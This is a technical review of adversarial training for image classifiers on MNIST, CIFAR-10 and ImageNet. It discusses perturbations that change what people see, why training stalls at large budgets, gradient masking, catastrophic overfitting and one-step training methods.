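Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, meaning that for 87% of test digits it provably predicts the original label under any perturbation within that budget. Its predictions matched people's labels on about 60% of the automated examples (63% in the detailed results) and on 12% of the manual ones, where guessing would give about 10%.

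These figures mostly reflect how often the attacks changed people's labels. The model gave the original label on 96% of the automated examples. People changed their labels on 37 of the 100, so a model that never changes its prediction could match them on at most 63. People changed their labels on 88% of the manual examples, so such a model could match them on at most 12%.

The proof is correct, but if a perturbation within the certified radius changes a digit's true label, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel the perturbed image. If the 50 hand-edited digits are typical of the test set, at least 75% of test digits (87% + 88% − 100%) have both a certificate at 0.4 and a perturbation within 0.4 that changes what people see.

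### What the model-by-model results show

Tramèr and colleagues also ran six models on the automated examples that had changed people's labels. The next table compares the results with each model's ordinary robust accuracy, which is measured against the original labels. ABS classifies a digit by how well a generative model of each class reproduces it, and Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The sparse Fourier model is a defence against attacks that change only a few pixels.

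| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Match with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Match with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Sparse Fourier | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 budget of 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

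The two models with high ℓ∞ robustness matched people on none of the label-changed digits at a budget of 0.3, and the undefended network matched them most often at both budgets. The other three models have almost no ℓ∞ robustness but also matched people less often than the undefended network, so robustness as measured here can't fully explain the lower agreement.

The percentages are also based on very few images. At 0.3, only about 21 images had changed label, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images and the gap between 14% and 19% is one image. In the earlier version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended network, ABS and the sparse Fourier model all matched people on none of the images at 0.3. That version supports the claim that robust models fail on these images, but not that robust training made them worse.

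Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence for the second claim. They used PGD to train a series of networks with the same architecture at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network's predictions matched people's labels on the altered digits. Even a network trained at 0.2, which had only 6% robust accuracy against PGD at 0.3, matched people's labels less often than an undefended network on examples at 0.3 and above. It was therefore more likely to miss real changes at budgets where it offered almost no protection against ordinary attacks.

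### How a network can learn to ignore real changes

A network can keep the same prediction when a perturbation visibly changes an image's class and still do well on ordinary test images. The rounding classifier from the previous section shows how, because rounding also erases grey strokes that people can see. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a 1 altered so that people read it as a 4. Rounding every pixel turns it back into the original 1. This mistake never shows up on ordinary test images because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits with few grey pixels.

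Tramèr and colleagues say such a network relies on "overly-robust" features, which remain predictive of the class in the dataset under large perturbations but don't determine what people see. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST and can remain so under perturbations of up to 0.4, but it would presumably be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

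They also model this effect. Each example has a hidden class z of +1 or −1. One feature, x₁ = z/2, determines the oracle label. Another, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. Among all the inputs a person could label, k is large, say 100, so x₂ equals z only 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, which they represent by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.01, x₂ equals z about 99.5% of the time.

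An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 from zero, but not the sign of x₂. A classifier therefore scores best at that budget by using x₂ alone. This classifier has 99.5% robust accuracy by the dataset's labels, but the attacker can perturb any example so that the classifier disagrees with the oracle.

If researchers know that a feature shouldn't matter, they can randomise it during training so the network cannot rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting each digit before adding the ℓ∞ perturbation. Robustness to large perturbation budgets became harder to learn, and the networks' predictions matched people's labels more often on altered digits. Networks trained at large budgets still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

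### How far the MNIST results can be trusted

With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the automated result is about 14% to 30% at a budget of 0.3 and 28% to 47% at 0.4. For the hand-edited digits, where the rate was 88% of 50, the interval is about 76% to 94%. The rates are imprecise, but chance alone can't explain the label changes at either budget.

The most striking result comes from images that a member of the research team made by hand. That matters less than it may seem, because robustness is a claim about every perturbation within a budget, and a single one that changes the label is enough to refute the assumption for that digit. When the automated method fails to find such a perturbation, that doesn't show the digit is safe. Both sets of results are lower bounds on the share of digits whose label can change.

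But they do not show how often adversarial training produces such images. PGD searches for perturbations that raise a network's loss, not for convincing pictures of another digit, so a perturbation budget can allow a label-changing image that training rarely or never produces.

MNIST's simplicity is a more serious limitation. Its digits are just a few strokes, and the automated attack depends on comparing images pixel by pixel. The standard perturbation budget for MNIST is also a far larger share of the pixel range than the one for CIFAR-10. The exact rates therefore shouldn't be applied to photographs, which need separate evidence.

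### Contrast and label changes in photographs

Tramèr and colleagues cite several reports of label changes in photographs. In one, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. In another, perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that models trained at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, such as those of Shaeiri and colleagues, may already ignore changes that matter.

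The perturbation size at which the correct label changes probably varies a great deal between photographs. Addepalli and colleagues propose that contrast is an important factor. An attacker can reduce the difference between an object and its background by up to twice the budget, so a budget of 16/255 is enough to remove or even reverse the difference if a bird is 30/255 brighter than the sky behind it, but most of the difference remains if the bird is 200/255 brighter.

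To measure an image's contrast, Addepalli and colleagues select the 20% of pixels that deviate most from the average and calculate the variance of their intensities. They then show adversarial examples for low-contrast and high-contrast images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN at several budgets. The high-contrast images still look like their original class at large budgets, while the low-contrast ones start to resemble another class at smaller budgets. Because many SVHN images have low contrast, they set the limit for imperceptible perturbations on that dataset at 4/255, half the standard budget.

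They hypothesize a link with contrast and support it with example images, not labels from independent viewers. Their training method also improves most over AWP on high-contrast images, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly.

### Robust networks can change what people see

The network that an attacker uses also affects whether the label changes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used four versions of one architecture to perturb photographs from Restricted ImageNet. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 online participants saw each test image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The researchers used simple trials showing a circle or triangle to correct for random answers.

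At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to give a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

The 90% figure doesn't prove that people saw a different object. Unreadable images could produce the same result, since someone guessing among nine categories would miss the original 89% of the time. In a more informative second experiment, Gaziv and colleagues chose a new category in advance and perturbed each image toward it. People reported the chosen category about 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. When the researchers instead blended in photographs of the chosen category within the same budget, people reported it no more often than they did for unperturbed images.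 The targeted perturbations also worked 55% of the time on ordinary photographs from the internet and social media.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "low-norm" because random noise of the same size doesn't affect people's judgements and typical ImageNet images are about 130 apart. In this report's terms, though, the budget is large, since a perturbation of 30 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image changes each value by about 20/255, five times the standard ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. The experiment therefore shows that label-changing perturbations of photographs are common at large budgets, but it doesn't show that they are common at standard ones.

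Adversarial training computes its attacks from the network being trained and keeps the original labels. At large perturbation budgets, the share of wrong labels may therefore grow as the network becomes more robust.

### Is 8/255 always harmless?

Researchers usually assume that a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 never changes the oracle label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using their strongest network, which had 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack at that budget. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images on which the attack had succeeded and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

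The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's errors and 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

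Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of the attacked test set correctly, assuming they would get every image right that the network got right. The attack targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

The human raters also made some errors that the perturbation didn't cause. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Since they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before the attack. All three raters were also on the research team, which makes the exact count less reliable.

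The team's other evidence comes from scaling laws, equations that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. With perfect synthetic training images, one of their equations reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The researchers fitted the constants to networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, trained on up to 100 million synthetic images. Converting the predicted loss to accuracy, they found that robust accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90%, close to their estimate for people.

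This match is suggestive, but it isn't strong independent confirmation. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times more than they used for their best network, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. The remaining loss could also reflect the architecture or training method. The human figure itself could fall as networks improve, because Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on more robust networks may change people's answers more often.

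Even if the true share of label changes is well below 7.3%, the human study gives good reason to doubt that 8/255 is harmless for every CIFAR-10 image. A budget of 16/255 allows all the same perturbations and more, so the share of images whose label can change cannot fall. Bartoldson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training produce invalid images. If so, networks learn from some wrong labels even at the standard budget.

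## Why training stalls at large budgets, and how a smaller budget helps

When the perturbation budget is large enough, adversarial training can fail even on the training images. The loss hardly falls, and the network ends up no more accurate than guessing. Either no setting of the network's weights can resist such large perturbations, or good weights exist and training doesn't find them. Training the same network at the same budget from a different starting point can help show which is true. If the loss then falls to a low value, good weights exist and the first attempt failed to find them. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, or the right method may not have been found yet.

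### A loss that stops falling

Sharma and Chen reported in 2018 that adversarial training on MNIST did no better than random guessing at budgets of 0.4 and above. To find where training breaks down, Shaeiri and colleagues trained a small convolutional network at a range of budgets and plotted the training loss after each epoch (one pass through the training images). The loss fell at budgets up to about 0.35, but not at larger ones. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the limit was about 16/255.

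They then varied the training set-up on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. They tried another way of choosing the random initial weights, a bigger network, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000 and several PGD settings. They also tried the optimisers stochastic gradient descent and Adam at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which control how far each update moves the weights. None of these changes helped. The loss did fall when they replaced PGD with the one-step FGSM attack, but the resulting network showed gradient masking.

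Shaeiri and colleagues concluded that these settings play no major role. Their search was fairly broad, but they mostly changed one setting at a time and never used a learning rate below 0.001.

### Extended Adversarial Training

The proposed remedy, Extended Adversarial Training, takes a network already trained at a smaller budget and trains it for five more epochs at the larger one. The first stage was 30 epochs at 0.3 on MNIST and 150 epochs at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The second stage kept the same settings, except that it left out data augmentation (random alterations that add variety to the training images) on CIFAR-10. This time the training loss fell substantially at the larger budget, including in an MNIST run where the budget rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work.

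The next table gives the test results against a 200-step PGD attack. An arrow marks a change of budget during training.

| Dataset | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at each test budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98% | 91% at 0.3, 15% at 0.4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 → 0.4 | 98% | 94% at 0.3, 90% at 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87% | 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255, 1% at 32/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 → 16/255 | 75% | 56% at 8/255, 32% at 16/255, 10% at 32/255 |
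| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 → 32/255 | 33% | 28% at 8/255, 24% at 16/255, 16% at 32/255 |

The MNIST result at 0.4 is good evidence that the original failure was a failure of optimisation, because the architecture, budget and learning rate were the same and only the starting weights differed. Shaeiri and colleagues also attacked the 0.4 network with many versions of PGD and could not reduce its accuracy significantly. A low training loss alone would not have shown that the network was robust, since the same procedure also produced a low loss at 0.5, where no classifier can be robust. The network lost no measurable clean accuracy, although robustness at 0.4 means keeping the original label on some perturbed digits that people would read differently.

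The CIFAR-10 network trained up to 16/255 gained 14 percentage points of robust accuracy at that budget and lost 12 points of clean accuracy. It also did slightly better at 8/255 than the network trained only at 8/255.

At 32/255, the method hardly worked. The 16% robust accuracy is only six points above what a network gets by giving every image the same label. The network lost more than half of its clean accuracy to gain those six points, and at 16/255 it was less robust than the network trained for that budget. Training reduced the loss from the new starting point, but this doesn't show that a good network exists at 32/255. Part of the problem may be that some perturbations of this size change an image's true label.

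### The loss along a line between two networks

To see why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line in the space of weights. Let θ₀ be the weights before training and θ₁ the weights after it. The plot shows

ℓ_ε(α) = L_ε( (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ ), for α from 0 to 1

where L_ε is the adversarial loss at budget ε. At each of 200 points along the line, they mixed the two sets of weights in the given proportion and measured the loss on 512 training images.

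With random initial weights, the curve was convex (bowl-shaped) for ordinary training and for small budgets, but lost that shape as the budget grew to 0.4. Gradient descent moves in whichever direction lowers the loss, so it can get stuck if the loss stays flat or rises on the way to a good solution. When the line started from weights trained at 0.3, the curve for a larger budget was close to convex again. The loss at the original budget of 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line. Shaeiri and colleagues infer that the second stage explores only a small region of weights that already resist perturbations within the smaller budget, which would explain why five epochs are enough.

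These plots are consistent with the explanation but can't establish it. Each shows a single line through a very high-dimensional space, and gradient descent doesn't have to follow that line, so it might easily go around a bump there. The smooth curve from the pre-trained network is also less surprising than it looks, because five epochs of further training may not move the weights very far.

### Small gradients early, erratic gradients late

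*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a more detailed account, illustrated with a model that has one input, x = 1, and one weight, θ. The loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), so training should make θ negative. With no attack, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 is 0.5.

An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can change x to anything between 0.4 and 1.6. If θ is negative, the attacker chooses 0.4 to make the weight less useful, and the loss's slope just below θ = 0 is only 0.2. If θ is positive, the attacker chooses 1.6, and the slope just above zero is 0.8. At a budget of 1.2, the attacker can push x down to −0.2. Moving θ away from zero in either direction then raises the loss, so the best choice is θ = 0, which makes the model ignore its input.

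A larger budget has two effects in this example. First, it weakens and eventually eliminates the gradient that should move the weights away from zero. Liu and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier with three or more classes, a large enough budget makes zero weights optimal. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but these also start with small weights and give almost equal probabilities to all classes. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a loss of log 10, or about 2.30, whatever the attacker does. Untrained MNIST networks had an average loss of 2.34 at a budget of 0.4, so they started slightly worse than a network that ignores the image.

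The other effect is that the gradient can change abruptly. In the example it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0, because the attacker switches from one end of the allowed range to the other. For deep networks with a smooth loss, Liu and colleagues prove the bound

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are any two sets of weights. The constant A measures how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and B measures how fast it changes with the image. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term shrinks to zero but the second does not. So a tiny weight update can change the worst-case perturbation, and therefore the gradient, by an amount that grows with the budget. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

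The bound allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen, so Liu and colleagues looked for them in trained networks. They shifted the weights slightly in opposite directions and ran PGD on both versions. PGD found nearly the same perturbations when the shift was along a random direction, but very different ones when it was along the direction where the loss curves most sharply. That curvature increased with the budget.

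Both effects appeared during training. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, networks trained with larger budgets had smaller gradients, moved less from their initial weights and reduced their errors more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates they had larger gradients, which suggests that their weights were still oscillating instead of converging. The CIFAR-10 budgets went only up to 8/255, so applying these findings to 16/255 or 32/255 is an extrapolation. On MNIST, the same pattern appeared for budgets up to 0.4.

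Narrow networks can also fail when every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training image. This can happen because many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The layers after it then produce a constant output, and no gradient passes back through the layer, so training cannot recover. Adversarial training makes this failure more likely because a unit that always outputs zero is unaffected by any perturbation.

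This account would explain why Extended Adversarial Training works. A network trained with a budget of 0.3 is well past the initial plateau and relies on features that survive fairly large perturbations, so the gradient is still usable when the budget rises to 0.4. An ordinarily trained network has also left the plateau, but an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can probably reverse most of the features it uses.

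### A lower learning rate also works on MNIST

Liu and colleagues also trained MNIST networks at a constant budget of 0.4 from random weights, which Shaeiri and colleagues had found impossible. These networks reached 98.4% clean accuracy and 91.4% robust accuracy against PGD.

The most likely reason is the learning rate. Liu and colleagues used Adam at 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate that Shaeiri and colleagues tried. When Liu's group raised the rate over the first ten epochs to 0.0003 or 0.001, results varied widely between runs, and some runs failed to converge. This fits the theory, since large updates are riskier when the gradient can change abruptly. But the two groups also used different networks and different training attacks (50 PGD steps of 0.01 versus 20 steps of 0.05), and nobody has isolated the cause.

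Width also mattered, as networks a quarter as wide failed at a constant budget of 0.4 even at the low learning rate. The 0.35 threshold therefore depends on the network and its settings, and is not a fixed property of MNIST or of adversarial training. Starting from a smaller budget may help mainly by allowing more settings to work. For example, Extended Adversarial Training succeeded at a learning rate of 0.001.

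Liu and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about the 90% in the table above. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, reduced their network's robust accuracy at 0.4 from 91.4% to 80.4%. Shaeiri and colleagues tried a different black-box attack, ZOO, without success, but acknowledged that it needed more tuning, so their network could have a similar weakness. Even a drop of ten points would leave its accuracy far above the 15% of the network trained only at 0.3.

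### Raising the budget during training

Extended Adversarial Training changes the budget once. Shaeiri and colleagues also tried increasing it gradually, which they call iterative adversarial training. On MNIST, they started the budget at zero and raised it by 0.01 per epoch, using a sudden rise in the training loss as the signal to stop. The network trained up to 0.4 had 98% clean accuracy and 91% robust accuracy at that budget, about the same as with a single change. Its first few epochs were almost ordinary training, so starting that way is not harmful in itself. The jump straight from zero to 0.4 probably causes the failure.

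On CIFAR-10, they tested several schedules, including linear and exponential ones. The resulting networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a similar approach. Their linear schedule sets the budget in epoch d of a period of D epochs to

ε(d) = ε_max · d/D, but never more than the target budget

For MNIST, the linear schedule uses an ε_max of 0.8 and a target of 0.4, so the budget rises for the first half of the 100 epochs and then stays constant. A second schedule follows a cosine curve, which rises slowly at first. Both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget and trained the narrow networks that otherwise failed to train. In the standard network, where a constant budget already worked, the linear schedule raised robust accuracy against Square from 80.4% to 83.0%.

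The CIFAR-10 experiments used a target of 8/255, where training doesn't stall anyway, and the gains were mixed. On VGG, the linear schedule raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% but hardly changed robust accuracy. On ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by one or two points and left clean accuracy about the same.

Liu and colleagues got their best results with periodic adversarial scheduling, which restarts both the learning rate and the budget twice during training and combines the predictions of three networks, one saved at the end of each period. Most of the improvement in robustness came from the learning-rate restarts and the combined predictions. With a constant budget, these raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy from 42.7% to 49.7%. Adding the budget schedule raised it only to 50.3%.

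### Curricula with a fixed budget

Training can also progress from easy to hard at a fixed budget. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) does this by increasing the number of PGD steps. Training begins with clean images, moves on to one-step attacks, and adds a step whenever accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs. An image counts towards that accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack used so far.

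This approach targets overfitting, not stalled optimisation. Cai and colleagues argue that a network trained on a strong attack from the start overfits to that attack and then does poorly on test images. The basic curriculum saved training time but did not improve robustness, because networks lost their resistance to weaker attacks when training moved on to stronger ones. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed examples from all the earlier attacks into every batch. They also rounded each pixel value to 4 bits before classification, so that different attacks would more often produce the same image.

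The reported robust accuracy rose from 46% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and from 40% to 76% on SVHN. These figures are probably too high. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it can cause gradient masking. Later CIFAR-10 networks of moderate size, such as those Addepalli and colleagues tested, reached only about 50% against AutoAttack at 8/255.

Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops each PGD attack soon after the network misclassifies the image, so the perturbed image stays near the decision boundary. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to cause a misclassification, so training gets harder without a preset schedule. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, reports that such curricula improve accuracy on clean images while preserving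 robustness, possibly because weak attacks early in training help networks generalise.

Addepalli and colleagues tested friendly adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a large training budget of 16/255. Compared with plain PGD training, it raised clean accuracy from 64.9% to 75.3% but lowered robust accuracy against GAMA-PGD at that budget from 26.7% to 22.9%.

### CIFAR-10 at 16/255 from a random start

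The plain PGD network in that comparison is hard to reconcile with the stall that Shaeiri and colleagues observed. Addepalli and colleagues trained it at 16/255 without first training it at a smaller budget, and it still learned something. Its robust accuracy at 16/255 was 11 points higher than that of a network trained at 8/255, although its clean accuracy was 16 points lower.

The two results may not conflict as much as they appear to. Shaeiri and colleagues describe failure above a threshold of roughly 16/255, so Addepalli and colleagues were training only at the edge of the difficult range. The groups also measured success differently. A network that classifies only about a quarter of attacked images correctly still has a high adversarial loss, so its loss curve could look almost flat even though its accuracy is well above chance. Shaeiri and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 and Addepalli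 and colleagues a ResNet-18, and the MNIST results show that the architecture and training settings can determine whether a run succeeds.

If training at 16/255 is possible from a random start, Extended Adversarial Training must produce a better network to be useful there. Addepalli and colleagues tested this by tuning each method to about 80% clean accuracy. Against GAMA-PGD at 16/255, Extended Adversarial Training reached 17.8% robust accuracy and ordinary PGD training reached 18.2%. Against Square and RayS together, they reached 25.1% and 25.4%. The 14-point gain in the original experiment therefore seems to depend on giving up clean accuracy. The test doesn't rule out an advantage at lower clean accuracy, such as that of the original network.

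The evidence for raising the budget gradually is better. Addepalli and colleagues' method keeps the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raises it steadily to 16/255. They report 77.2% clean accuracy and 24.9% robust accuracy against GAMA-PGD at 16/255 for a version that, apart from this schedule, is close to standard adversarial training with AWP. AWP-TRADES trained at a fixed 16/255 had 71.6% clean accuracy and 15.9% robust accuracy.

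The schedule may not explain the whole nine-point gain, because this version also generated its attacks with a different loss and doubled the image perturbation when computing the weight perturbation. But when Addepalli and colleagues undid similar changes one at a time in their full method, robust accuracy at 16/255 fell by less than two points, so the schedule probably accounts for much of the gain. If so, iterative adversarial training failed on CIFAR-10 because of the particular schedules or settings that Shaeiri and colleagues used, and not because of raising the budget itself.

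## Robustness that is only apparent

Training loss can fall because the attack used in training has become worse at finding the perturbations that cause errors, even if the network is not becoming more robust. This failure becomes more likely as the perturbation budget grows, and it can make a result at a large budget look much better than it is.

### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

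A trained network exhibits gradient masking when the loss around each image is so flat or so jagged that its gradient no longer points toward damaging perturbations. Those perturbations still exist, and an attack that searches more carefully or uses no gradients may find them.

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during adversarial training, usually with a one-step attack. The network still resists the attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that when a CIFAR-10 network was trained with FGSM at 8/255, its accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch.

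Catastrophic overfitting masks a network's gradients, but masking can also occur without it, for example when a classifier rounds its input. Catastrophic overfitting is usually easier to detect than these other forms of masking, because ten steps of PGD often expose it.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The collapsed network's accuracy against FGSM was 38% at a budget of 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Against PGD, the network's accuracy was below 0.2% at all three budgets. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists perturbations of certain sizes along the attack direction and fails at the sizes in between.

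### Why a longer step is less reliable

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line. If g is the gradient at the image x, the approximation is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g

Within an ℓ∞ budget, the right-hand side is largest when δ = ε · sign(g), which is the FGSM perturbation. The approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss, so its leading error grows with ε², while the predicted rise in loss grows only in proportion to ε.

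Suppose moving t/255 in the FGSM direction changes the loss by t − t²/20, in arbitrary units. A step of 8/255 raises the loss by 4.8, close to the maximum of 5 at 10/255. A step of 16/255 overshoots the maximum and raises the loss by only 3.2, and a step of 24/255 leaves the loss lower than on the clean image. Training on the image from the 24/255 step doesn't teach the network to resist the damaging perturbation at 10/255. PGD would do better because it recalculates the gradient along the way.

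Real networks show the same trend. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) compared the perturbations from FGSM and seven-step PGD on the same images and found that their directions diverged as the budget grew.

### An impossible result on MNIST

PGD can also give a false impression of robustness. Shaeiri and colleagues used Extended Adversarial Training to raise an MNIST network's perturbation budget from 0.3 to 0.5, and the network kept 80% accuracy against the PGD attack used in training. No classifier can be that accurate against every attack at that budget, because the grey-image attack described earlier limits accuracy to about 10%.

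The training attack took 25 steps of 0.05. When Shaeiri and colleagues used 1,000 steps of 0.01, accuracy fell to 30%. They then replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself and ran 2,000 steps, which lowered accuracy to between 14% and 20%. A step using the sign moves every pixel by the same amount, even where the gradient is almost zero and its sign is close to arbitrary, whereas a step using the raw gradient moves each pixel in proportion to its effect on the loss. They had to multiply the gradient by 50,000, which suggests that the loss was nearly flat around many images. Accuracy was still higher than any classifier could achieve against all the allowed perturbations, so even this attack was missing some of them.

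The training loss alone could have revealed the problem. Against the grey-image attack, a network can do no better than assign equal probability to all ten classes, which gives a loss of about 2.30. The reported training loss was 0.6, so the attack used in training was not finding the worst perturbations.

Shaeiri and colleagues then repeated the training with a finer attack that took 200 steps of size 0.005. The final training loss doubled to 1.2, and accuracy against that attack was 30%. The coarser attack also worked on the new network. They concluded that the original network had overfitted to a weak version of PGD, much as other networks overfit to FGSM, and that a sufficiently accurate attack would make training at 0.5 impossible.

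The stronger attacks hardly affected the network trained at 0.4, which is good evidence that most of its robustness is real. Plots of the loss around a test image also showed signs of masking at 0.5 but not at 0.4, though such plots cover only two directions around one image.

On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues saw no masking in similar plots at 16/255 and 32/255. They did not run the stronger attacks there, reasoning that accuracy was already low. Those attacks could still lower the 32% accuracy they report at 16/255, so that figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

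### Making one-step training more reliable

One-step training remains attractive because it takes less compute. Teymourian and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes through the network per batch, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD training. Several methods try to keep this saving while avoiding the collapse.

FGSM with a random start adds noise η to the image before computing the gradient:

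δ = Π( η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x + η)) )

Each entry of η is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, and Π clips the result to the budget. The noise varies the perturbations, so the network cannot fit one fixed pattern. N-FGSM uses stronger noise, typically up to 2ε, and leaves out the clipping. At a stated budget of 16/255, a single colour value can therefore move by up to 48/255 during training, three times the stated budget. Much of that movement is random, so it is less likely to change the oracle label than a targeted perturbation of the same size.

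Gradient alignment, or GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η) )

The penalty is zero if the gradient points the same way at the clean image and at a random point nearby, so it encourages a loss surface on which a single step works well. The extra gradient calculation slows training, by about 51% in Zhao and Bagchi's experiments.

SORA, the method from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the step:

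α = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

The number v is a running average of how closely the gradient at the perturbed image agrees with the gradient before the step. If the gradient hasn't changed, v is 1 and SORA sets α to its maximum, 2ε. If v falls to 0.5, α is 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then changes each colour value by a random step between 0 and α. Calculating v and α takes almost no extra computation, because training already produces the gradients.

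### How far one-step training scales

Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets, comparing SORA and N-FGSM with two other one-step methods. ATAS adapts the step size based on the gradient's magnitude, and MultiGrad suppresses weak parts of the gradient. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy against ten-step PGD.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
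|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6%, 61.5% | 87.3%, 41.9% | 86.9%, 12.1% | 83.9%, 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6%, 66.5% | 80.6%, 48.2% | 73.5%, 36.7% | 74.9%, 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4%, 66.4% | 79.1%, 48.7% | 69.4%, 37.5% | 61.2%, 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9%, 66.9% | 79.9%, 48.6% | 72.2%, 37.3% | 67.7%, 27.1% |

(The MultiGrad figures at 8/255 come from the paper's main results, because the sweep seems to list its AutoAttack accuracy by mistake.)

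At 4/255, three of the methods perform almost identically. At 16/255, MultiGrad collapses completely, although its results at 12/255 showed no sign of a problem. N-FGSM and SORA decline gradually. At 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's, but its robust accuracy is about two points lower. Teymourian and colleagues used one fixed configuration for each method, so MultiGrad might not collapse at 16/255 with different settings.

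The robust accuracies at 16/255 are probably too high, because ten-step PGD is a fairly weak test. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of both N-FGSM and SORA from about 49% to 44%. The gap was much larger on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where N-FGSM had 18.8% accuracy against ten-step PGD and 1.9% against AutoAttack.

The budget at which collapse begins also depends on the dataset and the starting weights. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, found that the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training on ImageNet fell from 25.9% at the standard budget of 4/255 to 0.08% at 6/255. Zhao and Bagchi found FGSM more stable when they started from a Swin transformer (a type of image network) that already had robust training. They trained all its weights for another 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories,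 and overfitting began at 12/255. At 16/255, the FGSM network's best robust accuracy was 10 points lower than a PGD-trained network's, and at 24/255 neither method produced a good network.

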